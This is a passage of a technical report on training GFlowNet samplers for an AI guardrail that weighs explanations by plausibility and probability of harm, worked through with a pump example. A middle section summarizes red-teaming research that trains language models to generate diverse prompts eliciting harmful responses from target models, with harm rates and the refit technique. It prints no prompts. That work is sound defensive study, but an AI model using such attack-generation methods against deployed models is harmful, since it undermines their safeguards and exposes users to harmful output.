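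Training a new sampler for each proposed action would defeat the purpose of amortization, so the network takes x as an input. Bengio's original proposal does the same, with one network covering all actions and contexts for a fixed body of data. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) describes the general scheme, in which the construction steps are the same for every x, only the rewards of the finished objects differ, and everything the network learns becomes a function of x. Goliński and colleagues handle a changing function in the same way, and point out that the designer must choose a distribution of cases to train on because no network will be accurate on all of them. For a guardrail, this means choosing which actions to train the sampler on. The sampler will probably be least accurate on unfamiliar actions, where a guardrail is most needed.

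The learned partition function Z must also depend on x. The trajectory balance loss is zero on every path only if Z equals the sum of the rewards. Leaving out the common factor P(D), that sum is 0.0161 for the faster pump and 0.0409 for the postponed oil change, so a single Z can't fit both. A Z that is too low can also hide the fact that the sampler is missing a hypothesis. Suppose a sampler for the faster pump proposes only the cracked rotor and the cracked casing, in the proportion 5 to 2. If Z is 0.0126, the sum of those two products, the loss is zero on all the sampler's own draws, even though it never proposes the jammed valve.

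Learning Z(x) is hard in practice. *Diverse Policy Optimization for Structured Action Space* (2023) trained a GFlowNet whose reward changed with the environment's state, and found that the network had great difficulty learning Z directly and needed more samples than with a single fixed reward.

More recent results are better. Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets*, trained one network, with a learned Z, for a whole family of rewards modelled on drug design. The sets of objects were small enough to list completely, so the error could be computed exactly. The network's error was 0.37 to 2.7 times what a perfect sampler would show on a finite number of draws. Networks trained for a single reward did better by a factor of 1.4 to 3.4 with the same computation. But the rewards in this family differed only in a few numerical settings.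 The actions an AI system might propose vary far more, so these figures are probably optimistic for a guardrail.

### Other ways to score harm

The probability of harm is the only score that makes π a posterior given harm, but other scores are possible. The following table applies four of them to the faster pump. In the severity column, harm is assumed to injure 1, 1, 2, 10 and 200 people under the five explanations, in order. The threshold column counts a hypothesis only if its probability of harm is at least 0.5.

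| Explanation | Plain posterior | Probability | Probability × severity | Threshold at 0.5 | exp(5s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose mounting bolt | 90% | 5.6% | 0.4% | 0 | 50.2% |
| Worn bearing | 8% | 9.9% | 0.6% | 0 | 4.9% |
| Cracked rotor | 1.5% | 55.9% | 7.0% | 75% | 16.7% |
| Cracked casing | 0.4% | 22.4% | 14.0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| Casing and relief valve | 0.1% | 6.2% | 78.0% | 5% | 8.2% |

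**Severity.** Weighting by the probability of harm treats a bruise the same as an explosion if both count as harm. Multiplying by severity corrects this, and Z(x) becomes the expected number of injuries, here 0.26. The draws then go mostly to the worst case and are very sensitive to its estimated severity, which nobody knows well. Revising the 200 injuries to 20,000 would send 99.7 percent of the draws to the jammed valve. A designer could limit this by capping severity. *RADIUM* (2024), a method for finding disturbances that make robots fail, multiplies the likelihood of each disturbance by a factor that is 1 at the severity that counts as failure and shrinks exponentially below it. Above it, the factor levels off, at about 2.7 in the standard form of the function. The paper uses sampling because a search for only the most severe or the most likely failure would give an incomplete picture.

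A threshold score is 1 for a dangerous hypothesis and 0 for any other, and Z(x) is the probability that one of the dangerous hypotheses is correct, here 2 percent. If each simulated run either fails or doesn't, as in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), this score equals the probability of harm. But a hypothesis about the world usually leaves the outcome uncertain. A hypothesis with a posterior of 0.5 and a harm probability of 0.4 adds 20 percentage points to the total risk, yet a harm-probability threshold of 0.5 gives it no weight. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a yes/no indicator if the tested system provides nothing more, and favours the more confident failures if the system reports a probability.

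A threshold can also make the sampler harder to train. Trajectory balance takes the logarithm of the reward, so a reward of zero must be replaced with a small positive number. If every hypothesis below the threshold gets the same small number, the sampler can learn to draw only one of them, set Z equal to its reward, and have zero loss on its own draws. This happened in one of Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner's experiments, on 65,536 short sequences of which 92 percent had the minimum reward. A sampler trained only on its own draws covered 17 percent of the high-reward regions on average. Drawing half of each training batch uniformly from all the sequences raised this to 99.8 percent.

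The trouble comes from a flat reward combined with rare targets. When good sequences were about as rare but no rule cut off the reward, a sampler trained on its own draws still covered only 81 percent. When good sequences were more common, training found all the high-reward regions even though 82 percent of the sequences had the minimum reward. If the harm score is a threshold, an action that is safe under nearly every hypothesis creates both conditions.

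In *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020) looked for traffic scenarios in which a cyclist comes dangerously close to a self-driving car. They weighted each scenario by its risk plus a constant times its likelihood in real traffic. The likelihood term stopped the generator from proposing cyclists who rode in the opposite direction to those in the real data. But a sum still gives weight to scenarios that are risky but impossible. This is tolerable when each scenario consists of four numbers. In a space of hypotheses it would make the target unusable, because endlessly many refuted theories predict disaster, and each would keep a weight of about 1. Multiplying risk by likelihood would give those theories no weight.

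### The exponential tilt

The last column of the table multiplies the posterior by exp(βs) with β = 5. This factor is always between 1 and e^5, or about 148, so the harmless loose bolt keeps half of the draws. If the dangerous hypotheses together have a posterior of one in a million, β has to be about 14 before they can make up half of the draws. If β is too large, the draws go to the hypotheses with the highest harm score almost regardless of plausibility. At β = 10, the jammed valve already gets 36 percent of the draws.

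The exponential form has two advantages. It accepts any score, including negative or unbounded ones such as a distance from failure. It also changes the original distribution as little as possible while reaching a required average score. In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) measure this change by the KL divergence, which for a new distribution q and an original p is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. Among all distributions whose average score is at least c, the one with the smallest KL divergence from p is proportional to p · exp(βS), where S is the score and β depends on c.

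The proof writes q as r · p, where r is the factor by which q changes each probability. The KL divergence is then the average of r · log r under p, and the two constraints are that r averages to 1 and r · S averages to at least c. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

```
log r + 1 + λ − β·S = 0
```

where λ and β are the multipliers for the two constraints. So r is a constant times exp(βS), and because the problem is convex, no other solution does as well.

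The result also covers the harm-tilted target. If S is the logarithm of the harm score s, then exp(βS) is s^β, which equals s when β is 1. The harm-tilted target is therefore the smallest change to the posterior that reaches its average log harm score, while tilting by exp(βs) is the smallest change that reaches a given average harm score. In the pump example, draws from the harm-tilted target have an average harm score of 0.60. Tilting by exp(βs) with β of about 6.4 reaches the same average with a KL divergence of 2.6 instead of 3.0, but it gives the loose bolt 26 percent of the draws instead of 5.6 percent. It offsets these extra draws by drawing the two casing hypotheses more often. Staying close to the posterior is useful when the posterior describes realistic behaviour that the samples should preserve. It matters less for a guardrail that looks for dangerous explanations.

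### When tilting raises the failure rate

Tilting can fail if the score predicts failure poorly. Khandait and colleagues show that an exponential tilt raises the probability of drawing a failure if and only if exp(βS) is larger on average among failures than among non-failures. This holds if, for every threshold, failures are at least as likely as non-failures to score above it. The score doesn't have to be calibrated or separate the two groups perfectly.

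If it does separate them, the result is much stronger. Let p be the original probability of failure, and suppose every failure scores at least m higher than every non-failure. Then

```
P(failure after tilting) ≥ 1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p)/p) · exp(−βm) )
```

With p = 0.001 and m = 0.5, the bound is 13 percent at β = 10 and 96 percent at β = 20.

Tilting the posterior by the true probability of harm, s, never lowers the average of s. The average after tilting is the posterior average of s² divided by the posterior average of s, which is always at least the posterior average of s. In the pump example, tilting raises the average from 0.016 to 0.60. Tilting by a learned estimate of s could lower it.

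Khandait and colleagues also argue that searching in two stages is wasteful when a failure needs two rare conditions. If an input falls in the dangerous region with probability δ, and a run from that region fails with probability ε, an ordinary draw fails with probability δε, so the first failure takes about 1/(δε) draws. If both probabilities are 1 percent, that is 10,000 draws. Choosing better inputs can raise the failure rate to at most ε if the second stage is unchanged.

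In the pump example, the casing is cracked with probability 0.005, and a cracked casing comes with a jammed relief valve 20 percent of the time. A search that looked only at cracked casings, and otherwise followed the posterior, would propose the jammed valve in at most a fifth of its draws. Tilting whole hypotheses can exceed that limit if the score favours the combination. This advantage disappears when the input fully determines the run. Khandait and colleagues prove that tilting the input and run together is then the same as tilting the input alone. Their benchmarks use deterministic systems, so the results don't test the argument about two rare conditions.

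### What DIFFTILT found

DIFFTILT searches for inputs that make a simulated system break a stated rule. It first uses pairs of inputs and the resulting runs to train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples step by step. A second network learns to predict how close a run is to failure, and its gradient steers the diffusion model toward failures. DIFFTILT then runs the simulation on one of the proposed inputs, adds the result to the second network's training data, and repeats until it finds a failure or runs out of simulations.

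Khandait and colleagues compared it with FReaK, an existing method that approximates the system by a linear model and optimizes the input. They ran each task ten times. The table gives the success rate and the average number of simulations in successful runs, for a diffusion model trained on 4,000 points and 16 initial simulations.

| Task | FReaK | DIFFTILT |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission, ten rules | 10/10 on all; 1.1 to 8.7 simulations | 10/10 on six, 9/10 on one, 0/10 on three; 3.5 to 25.5 simulations |
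| Car convoy, three simpler rules | 10/10 on all; 3.0 to 5.7 | 9/10 or 10/10; 9.3 to 18.3 |
| Car convoy, rule CC4 | 10/10; 176.7 | 3/10; 25.3 |
| Car convoy, rule CC5 | 10/10; 48.2 | 9/10; 19.7 |
| Car convoy, rule CCx | 10/10; 110.5 | 10/10; 18.1 |
| Tractor-trailer, four open or obstacle courses | 1/10 to 8/10; 98 to 133 | 10/10 on all; 19.8 to 44.9 |
| Tractor-trailer, two parking tasks | 10/10; 26.8 and 50.8 | 10/10; 56.3 and 46.6 |

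FReaK was clearly better on the transmission. Two of DIFFTILT's three complete failures there involved gear changes. Gears are discrete, so many inputs got the same score and the gradient gave no direction, much as with a threshold score. DIFFTILT had no such trouble with two other gear rules. Khandait and colleagues attribute the third failure to the smooth inputs, with which most tools fail on that rule.

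DIFFTILT did best on the tractor-trailer, where "failure" meant reaching a goal position. But it was guided by a measure of progress toward the goal throughout the run, while FReaK, which can't use such a measure, had only a formula for whether the vehicle reached the goal. Some of DIFFTILT's advantage therefore comes from the richer measure and not from the tilt. The evaluation also didn't compare DIFFTILT with untilted draws from the same diffusion model, which would have isolated the effect of tilting.

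The simulation counts slightly overstate DIFFTILT's efficiency. On CC4, the figure of 25.3 covers only the three runs that succeeded, and every run was limited to 46 simulations, far fewer than FReaK's average of 177. The counts also leave out the data used to train the diffusion model, though that data can be reused across rules. With 500 training points instead of 4,000, DIFFTILT never succeeded on two of the six tractor-trailer tasks and succeeded every time on only one.

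The strength of the tilt, β, also mattered. Khandait and colleagues chose it separately for each system after a rough search, and used 10, 20 and 100. Values below 1 had almost no effect, and values above 100 made the results worse. The researchers expect a large β to magnify errors in the diffusion model, because it pushes samples into regions with little training data.

DIFFTILT stops at the first failure, so these benchmarks measure how quickly a tilted search finds one. A guardrail's sampler would also need to find the other kinds of failure, in roughly the right proportions.

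## Tempering plausibility and harm separately

The harm-tilted target multiplies plausibility by harm, which fixes how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. A designer who wants a different balance can raise each factor to its own power:

```
π(h|x) ∝ P(h|D)^a · s(h,x)^b
```

Statisticians call this tempering. The temperature of a factor is one divided by its power. A power above 1 widens the gaps between hypotheses, and a power below 1 narrows them. In the pump example, the cracked rotor is 15 times as plausible as the jammed relief valve. That ratio becomes 225 at a = 2 and about 3.9 at a = 0.5. Plausibility has no effect at a = 0, and harm has no effect at b = 0.

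Tempering needs no new information, because the GFlowNet's reward becomes [P(h) · P(D|h)]^a · s(h,x)^b and the unknown P(D)^a is the same for every h. But the partition function Z(x) is the total probability of harm only when a and b are both 1.

| Explanation | a=1, b=1 | a=2, b=2 | a=1, b=2 | a=0.5, b=1 | a=1, b=10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose mounting bolt | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0% |
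| Worn bearing | 9.9% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Cracked rotor | 55.9% | 82.4% | 55.8% | 43.6% | 3.6% |
| Cracked casing | 22.4% | 13.2% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 56.1% |
| Casing and relief valve | 6.2% | 1.0% | 10.3% | 18.8% | 40.2% |

Raising both powers to 2 gives the cracked rotor 82 percent of the draws, because it already had the largest product, and reduces the jammed valve to 1 percent. Raising only the harm power moves draws toward the more dangerous explanations, and the jammed valve rises to 10 percent. Lowering only the plausibility power has a stronger effect in the same direction, and the jammed valve rises to 19 percent.

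### An exchange rate and a sharpness

The two powers are easier to understand after a small rearrangement:

```
P(h|D)^a · s(h,x)^b = [ P(h|D)^(a/b) · s(h,x) ]^b
```

The ratio a/b determines how the hypotheses rank, and the overall size of the powers determines how strongly the sampler concentrates on the top-ranked ones. The columns for a = 1, b = 2 and a = 0.5, b = 1 rank the explanations identically, but the first puts more weight on the top of the ranking. If one hypothesis has half the harm score of another, it must be 2^(b/a) times as plausible to get the same weight. That factor is 2 when the powers are equal and 1,024 when a = 1 and b = 10.

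Different decision rules require different powers. Estimating the total probability of harm requires a = b = 1. Finding the single largest product of plausibility and harm requires equal powers that are as large as possible, and Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling at a low temperature for this purpose. At a = b = 4, the cracked rotor takes 97 percent of the draws, and the guardrail would use its harm score of 0.6. The rule from Proposition 4.5 takes the highest harm score among all sufficiently plausible hypotheses. If its plausibility cut-off admits the jammed valve, the answer should be 1.0, but a sampler with a = b = 4 would propose the jammed valve only about once in 7,000 draws. This rule requires a low ratio a/b and some way to exclude implausible hypotheses.

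### Flooding

The second requirement matters because a low plausibility power can ruin the target. Suppose there are 10,000 additional far-fetched explanations of the vibrating pump, each involving a different unrecorded fault that makes disaster certain. If each has a posterior of one in a billion and a harm score of 1, their combined posterior is one in 100,000.

With a = b = 1, the far-fetched explanations get 0.06 percent of the draws, which is too few to matter. Their share rises to 65 percent with a = 0.5 and to 99.9 percent with a = 0.1. At a = 0.5, each realistic explanation still has at least 30 times the weight of any far-fetched one, but there are only five realistic explanations, and the far-fetched ones are numerous enough to get most of the draws.

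The general rule follows from adding up equal terms. If N hypotheses share a total posterior of M equally, each has a posterior of M/N, and their combined tempered weight (before the harm score) is

```
N · (M/N)^a = M^a · N^(1−a)
```

At a = 1 the number N drops out, so splitting an idea into more versions doesn't change its total weight. Below 1, the total weight grows with the number of versions. The problem is worse when hypotheses can be programs of any length. Suppose each extra bit of length nearly doubles the number of programs that fit the data equally well, because a longer program has room for one more irrelevant detail. Under the 2^(-L) prior, each program has half the weight of one a bit shorter, so the total stays about level. At a = 0.5 each has 0.71 times the weight, and the total grows by about 41 percent per bit. Over a hundred bits it grows by a factor of about 10^15, and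 almost every draw is one of the longest programs the sampler can build.

Powers above 1 cause the opposite problem. In the valve example, if "A causes B" came in 10,000 near-identical versions, it would still receive 98 percent of the draws from the ordinary harm-tilted target, but only 38 percent with a = b = 2 and 0.5 percent with a = b = 3. Most draws would then be "B causes A", which has a harm score of 0.01. Sampling at a low temperature is therefore risky unless something first groups the near-duplicates.

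Flooding also occurs in practice when a reward has no plausibility factor to limit the combined weight of the many low-reward objects. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues, 2025) considers a sampler that has just built the best possible sequence and must choose between stopping and adding more pieces. Its probability of stopping depends on how that sequence's reward compares with the total reward of everything it could still build. With 20 possible pieces and five more positions, there are 3.2 million longer sequences. If each has at least a thousandth of the best sequence's reward, a sampler that matches its target perfectly will stop at the best one less than 0.04 percent of the time.

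They replace the sum over future objects with something between a sum and a weighted average. In their largest test, designing a fluorescent protein 237 amino acids long, the best distinct proteins from an ordinary GFlowNet had an average predicted score of 1.90, compared with 2.05 to 2.95 for versions of their method. This suits drug design, where only the best candidates matter. But for a guardrail at a = 1, a large group of individually unlikely hypotheses gets its share because one of them might be correct, and averaging over them would discard real risk.

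If the designer wants to weaken the influence of the data without inviting a flood, there is a more conservative option, which is to temper the likelihood and leave the prior alone:

```
π(h|x) ∝ P(h) · P(D|h)^d · s(h,x)^b
```

The prior still sums to one, so for discrete data no group of hypotheses can have more total weight than its prior probability, however many members it has. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that a likelihood power below 1 typically makes inference more robust when the model of the data is wrong, and that a power above 1 often gives tighter posteriors when the model is right. As d approaches 0, however, the evidence loses its effect on the target. A lower power is also not always more accurate. *Power-scaled Bayesian Inference with Score-based Generative Models* (2025) varied the likelihood power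 from 0 to 16 while reconstructing underground structure from one seismic image, and the reconstruction was closest to the truth at a power of 2. A result from one image is weak evidence about which power to use elsewhere.

### The closest experiment

The nearest thing to a test of separate powers comes from red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a language model misbehave. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained a small language model, GPT-2, as a GFlowNet that writes test prompts. A classifier estimated the probability that the tested model's response to a prompt was harmful. A reference language model supplied the likelihood of the prompt itself, to keep the prompts natural. The reward was

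```
R(prompt) = exp( (1/β) · average log harm score ) · likelihood^(1/γ)
```

The average is over five responses to the prompt. In this report's notation, the harm power is b = 1/β and the plausibility power is a = 1/γ. Lee and colleagues normally used β = 0.1 and γ = 1, so b = 10 and a = 1. The analogy to hypotheses is imperfect because a text's likelihood measures how natural it reads, and a natural prompt isn't true in the way a hypothesis about a pump can be.

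They found the two factors hard to balance, and illustrate this with three generated prompts, all with harm scores above 0.9. Their log-likelihoods are about −83, −88 and −26, so the third gets more than 10^24 times the weight of either of the others. It is also the shortest, and a text's likelihood shrinks with every added word, much as the 2^(-L) prior shrinks with every added bit. The harm score would have to be raised to a power above 2,000 for the second prompt to rank above the third.

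Likelihood can vary by dozens of orders of magnitude between texts, while even a harm score of 0.01 is only two orders of magnitude below 1. At b = 10, a harm score of 0.01 lowers a prompt's log reward by about 46, less than the gap of 57 between the first prompt and the third. A short harmless prompt can therefore outweigh a longer harmful one, and a sampler that matches the target exactly would produce a lot of harmless text.

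To test the effect of the harm power, Lee and colleagues trained samplers with β from 0.01 to 1.0, or harm powers from 100 down to 1. They measured the harm rate as the share of generated prompts whose response the classifier rated as more likely harmful than not. They measured diversity as the average distance between the prompts in a space where similar texts lie close together. The GFlowNet reached a high harm rate only at settings where its prompts were much less diverse, and its harm rate was much lower at settings where they stayed diverse.

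### Refitting on stored samples

Their remedy was to add a second training stage. During GFlowNet training, the program stores every prompt with a harm score above 0.7 and a log-likelihood above −100. It then resets the network to its starting point and trains it to imitate the stored prompts, weighting them equally. The second stage took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first.

| Method, tested on Gemma-2b-it | Harm rate |
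|---|---|
| GFlowNet alone | 11.57% |
| GFlowNet, then refit | 85.16% |
| REINFORCE (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 98.45% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 0.00% |

The REINFORCE row shows why the harm rate isn't enough to judge a sampler, since that sampler wrote nearly the same prompt every time. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the two-stage method stored 9,021 prompts and reached a harm rate of 62.71 percent. When Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus for the first stage instead, that stage found no prompts that met the thresholds, so the second stage had no training data. The first stage alone was enough against two models with little safety training, but its harm rate fell against safety-trained models, which Lee and colleagues attribute to how few prompts earn a high reward.

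After the refit, diversity and harm rate depended much less on β. But the refit also changes the target: it weights every stored sample that passes both thresholds equally, as if both powers were zero, and discards the rest. In the pump example, a harm threshold of 0.7 would keep the cracked casing and the jammed valve and give each half of the draws. It would discard the cracked rotor, which has a harm score of 0.6 and accounts for more than half of the total risk. That's a reasonable trade for someone collecting test prompts. But a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm would lose the proportions it needs, and would have to recompute each proposed hypothesis's prior, likelihood and harm score to recover them.

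The second stage's reuse of stored prompts might carry over well to a guardrail. To attack a different model, Lee and colleagues rescored the stored prompts with the new model's responses, filtered them again and repeated only the refit. This gave clearly higher harm rates than reusing the old sampler unchanged. A new proposed action changes s(h,x) but not P(h|D), so a guardrail could likewise reuse a store of plausible hypotheses for many actions. The store can only supply hypotheses that an earlier search has found, though, and Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) later found in *Active Attacks* that the GFlowNet's prompts kept to a few kinds of harm.

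Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stable-GFlowNet* that the likelihood factor distorts the target, because the reference model is often just the untrained attacker and the sampler ends up imitating it. But without the factor, meaningless strings flood the target, because harm classifiers give them scores of around 0.2 to 0.3 and they vastly outnumber sentences. So they replace the factor with a hard cut-off. For each prompt, they average the log-probabilities of its least likely words under the reference model, and set the reward to zero if the average is too low. Otherwise, the reward depends only on harm.

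Their sampler found 134 distinct successful prompts while the GFlowNet baseline found 17, with a success rate of 92 percent. They changed the loss and filtered out noisy comparisons at the same time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the cut-off.

The objection fails for hypotheses about the world, because the posterior belongs in the target. The cut-off is still attractive because at most 1,000 hypotheses can have a posterior of 0.001 or more, which limits any flood. Proposition 4.5 uses plausibility in the same way. But a cut-off needs a posterior for each hypothesis, and therefore an estimate of P(D), whereas a tempered product needs only relative weights.

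### Why sharp targets are hard to train on

High powers make the target more selective but the network harder to train. Trajectory balance compares logarithms, and a power multiplies the logarithm of the reward. For two equally plausible hypotheses with harm scores of 0.9 and 0.45, the log rewards differ by 0.69 at b = 1, by 69 at b = 100 and by almost 3,500 at b = 5,000. An untrained sampler gives the two similar probabilities, so no single value of Z fits both. At b = 5,000 the squared error on such a pair is in the millions, so a few samples dominate each training step.

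A high power also gives a GFlowNet little incentive to explore regions of middling reward, which can lead to mode collapse (*QGFN*, 2024). In the pump example, a sampler at b = 10 gets almost no reward for proposing the worn bearing. If the search would naturally go from bearing faults to rotor faults, it now gets little reward for the step in between.

How high the power should be depends on the problem. *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks* (2026) compared powers on two RNA sequence design tasks. On the first, a power of 20 gave the highest average reward by a clear margin, and a power of 1 did much worse than the rest. On the second, harder task, a power of 10 did best overall, while 20 gave a higher average reward but made training unstable.

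In a guardrail, the range of harm scores would vary from one action to the next. If the scores range from 0.001 to 1 for one action, b = 1 favours the most dangerous hypothesis over the safest by 1,000 to 1. If they range from 0.3 to 0.9 for another, the same preference requires b to be about 6.3. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023) describes a similar problem in training one network to schedule many different computations. The best temperature differed between computations, so a single fixed temperature was a poor choice.

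### A sampler that takes the temperature as input

That paper gave the network the temperature as an extra input, so one sampler covers a whole family of targets. The network receives the logarithm of the temperature because the right behaviour changes fastest at temperatures near zero.

Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets* that such networks can be harder to train than ordinary ones. They proposed a method called Logit-GFN. A policy network gives each possible next step a score, called a logit, and exponentiating the logits gives the step probabilities. Logit-GFN divides all the logits by a learned function of the power, so a higher power can make every choice more decisive without any change to the rest of the network. The partition function also depends on the power, so a second small network learns it. All of this work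 raises the whole reward to one power, which corresponds to a = b.

Scaling the logits is only an approximation. Suppose the first step leads either to one object with reward 3 or to a group of ten objects with reward 1 each. At a power of 1, the sampler should take the first branch 23 percent of the time. At a power of 3, the rewards are 27 and 1, so it should take the first branch 73 percent of the time. Tripling the logits learned at a power of 1 would instead lower the share to under 3 percent, because the ten objects have the higher total reward at that power. The network needs the power as an input to get this right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the scaling can be combined with feeding the power into the network, though this made little difference in their tests.

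The Logit-GFN experiments covered four tasks of designing small molecules and short genetic sequences. On two of them, the temperature-conditional networks trained at powers between 10 and 50, and their loss was then measured at a power of 5,000. An ordinary GFlowNet trained at 5,000 was extremely unstable, the earlier kind of temperature-conditional network was less unstable, and Logit-GFN was stable. In another test, the networks learned from a fixed set of examples at low powers and then generated samples at higher powers. Logit-GFN produced objects with better rewards than any in the examples, while ordinary GFlowNets trained at those higher powers did worse. Logit-GFN also found more modes than every baseline on all four tasks.

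These results are encouraging, but they come from small problems with three random seeds each, and Kim and colleagues say they haven't fully explored very complex ones. The method would be useful for a guardrail because an operator could sample the same network at a = b = 1 to estimate risk and at a high power to look for the worst case. Controlling plausibility and harm separately would require two inputs and a partition function that depends on both inputs and the action.

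*Amortized Simulation-Based Inference* illustrates half of this approach with a network that takes the likelihood power as an input, so the user can choose it after training. Training draws powers at random from a bounded range that includes 1, partly because the posterior can become degenerate outside it. A harm-tilted version should have a lower limit on *a* for the same reason, since flooding sets in quickly as *a* falls.

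### Annealing from flat to sharp

Another way to reach a sharp target is to start with a flat one and sharpen it in stages, which is called annealing. For example, in chemistry, Schopmans and Friederich (2025), in *Temperature-Annealed Boltzmann Generators*, trained a network to sample the shapes that small protein fragments take at room temperature, 300 kelvin. The probability of a shape is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is its energy, T is the temperature and k is a constant. The distribution at 300 kelvin is therefore the distribution at 1,200 kelvin raised to the fourth power and rescaled.

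Training directly at 300 kelvin on the network's own samples missed some of the molecule's rarer shapes, because the modes are too far apart at that temperature. At 1,200 kelvin the modes merge, and the same training worked. Schopmans and Friederich then cooled the target in nine steps of roughly 15 percent each. At every step they drew samples from the current network, weighted each by its probability under the next target divided by its probability under the network, resampled in proportion to these weights, and trained the network on the result. Going from 1,200 to 300 kelvin in one step would have failed, because too few of the hot samples are typical of the cold distribution.

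The table shows the error in the distribution of the fragments' main bending angles, where zero is perfect.

| Fragment | Direct training at 300 K | Annealed from 1,200 K |
|---|---|---|
| Dipeptide | 0.0175 | 0.0020 |
| Tetrapeptide | 0.30 | 0.0026 |
| Hexapeptide | 0.54 | 0.0086 |

On the tetrapeptide and the hexapeptide, the collapsed networks scored better than the annealed ones on effective sample size, a common estimate of how many independent draws from the target a set of samples is equivalent to. The estimate uses the network's own samples, so it misses any region the network doesn't reach. An operator who relied on it would have picked the sampler that had lost most of the rarer shapes.

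The same idea works for discrete objects. *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) raised the power on the target linearly from 0 to 1 over half of the training for every method it tested. This gave a consistent gain, though a smaller one for methods that already explored with MCMC. The schedule can also be set automatically. *Efficient Training of Boltzmann Generators Using Off-Policy Log-Dispersion Regularization* (2026) describes a method that chooses each temperature through a constraint on the distribution's entropy (how spread out it is), with a separate constraint on how far the distribution may move per step. The paper itself used a simpler, hand-picked temperature schedule and kept only the limit on movement.

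Whether to anneal the temperature or feed it into one network is unsettled. Schopmans and Friederich tried both, and annealing was more accurate and needed fewer samples. Kim and colleagues combined the two on one molecule task, sampling from their temperature-conditional network at gradually rising powers while training it. The network found more modes this way than with powers drawn uniformly. With falling powers, it found modes quickly at first and then fell behind.

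Annealing over hypotheses requires care about which power to start low. A molecule has a fixed number of atoms, so heating it spreads probability over a manageable set of shapes. But if a sampler for the pump started at a = b = 0.1, the 10,000 far-fetched explanations would have 99.8 percent of the starting probability, and the network would spend its early training on them.

Keeping a = 1 and raising only the harm power avoids this. Sampling then starts from the plain posterior, where the three kinds of crack make up 2 percent of draws. Their share rises to 9 percent at b = 0.25, then to 29, 62 and 84 percent as b increases to 1. Ten thousand draws at the start would include about 200 cracks and about ten jammed valves, which is enough for the first reweighting. If the dangerous explanations together had a posterior of one in a million, the same number of draws would almost certainly contain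 none, and reweighting cannot add a hypothesis that isn't in the sample.

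## Mixing the tilted target with the plain posterior

Raising the harm score to a power below 1 softens the tilt, but a hypothesis with a harm score of zero still gets no draws. A designer can fix this by taking a share λ of the draws from the plain posterior and the rest from the harm-tilted target. The hypotheses then come from the mixture

```
q(h|x) = λ · P(h|D) + (1−λ) · π(h|x)
```

### A floor under the harm score

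The mixture looks like two targets, but it is also a single target with a slightly different harm score. Substituting π(h|x) = P(h|D) · s(h,x) / Z(x) gives

```
q(h|x) = P(h|D) · [ λ + (1−λ) · s(h,x)/Z(x) ]

       = [ (1−λ)/Z(x) ] · P(h|D) · [ s(h,x) + c ]     with c = λ · Z(x) / (1−λ)
```

The factor (1−λ)/Z(x) is the same for every h, so q is proportional to P(h|D) · (s + c). Adding a constant c to the harm score therefore mixes in the plain posterior with weight λ = c/(Z(x) + c). A GFlowNet can learn the mixture directly from the reward P(h) · P(D|h) · (s + c).

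For the faster pump, Z(x) is 0.0161, so λ = 0.5 makes c equal to 0.0161. The loose bolt's weight is 0.90 × (0.001 + 0.0161) = 0.0154 out of a total of 0.0322, or 47.8 percent. This is the average of its 90 percent under the plain posterior and its 5.6 percent under the tilted target.

| Explanation | Plain posterior | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | Tilted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose mounting bolt | 90% | 47.8% | 14.0% | 5.6% |
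| Worn bearing | 8% | 9.0% | 9.7% | 9.9% |
| Cracked rotor | 1.5% | 28.7% | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Cracked casing | 0.4% | 11.4% | 20.2% | 22.4% |
| Casing and relief valve | 0.1% | 3.2% | 5.6% | 6.2% |

The constant has to go inside the product. Outside it, the constant would flood the target with refuted hypotheses.

### What the floor protects, and its price

Suppose the scorer mistakenly gives the cracked rotor a harm score of one in a million instead of 0.6. The tilted target would then propose the rotor about once in 470,000 draws, while the half-and-half mixture would propose it about once in 130. The mixture gives every hypothesis at least λ times its plain posterior probability, so the protection is weaker for less plausible hypotheses. If the scorer made the same mistake about the jammed relief valve, the mixture would propose it only once in 2,000 draws. Proposing a hypothesis helps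 only if something then examines it more carefully, because the same scorer would repeat its mistake.

The floor also helps training by removing the zero rewards that a threshold score produces, which trajectory balance can't handle. A hypothesis that scores zero instead gets the reward c · P(h) · P(D|h), which still depends on how plausible it is. The floor also narrows the range of log rewards the network has to learn. Without it, a harm score of one in a billion contributes −20.7 to the log reward, but with c = 0.0161 no score contributes less than about −4.1.

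The mixture draws harmful hypotheses less often than the tilted target does. Each hypothesis keeps at least 1−λ of its tilted probability, so the number of draws needed to find it rises by a factor of at most 1/(1−λ). To have a 95 percent chance of drawing the jammed valve at least once, the guardrail needs 47 draws from the tilted target or 94 from the half-and-half mixture.

### One constant, many actions

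Since λ equals c/(Z(x) + c), a fixed c gives different mixtures for different actions. With c = 0.0161, the plain posterior supplies half the draws for the faster pump, 28 percent for the postponed oil change, and 4 percent for forcing the valve open. For an action whose probability of harm is one in a million, only about one draw in 16,000 comes from the tilted target, so the tilt nearly disappears for the actions where harmful explanations are hardest to find.

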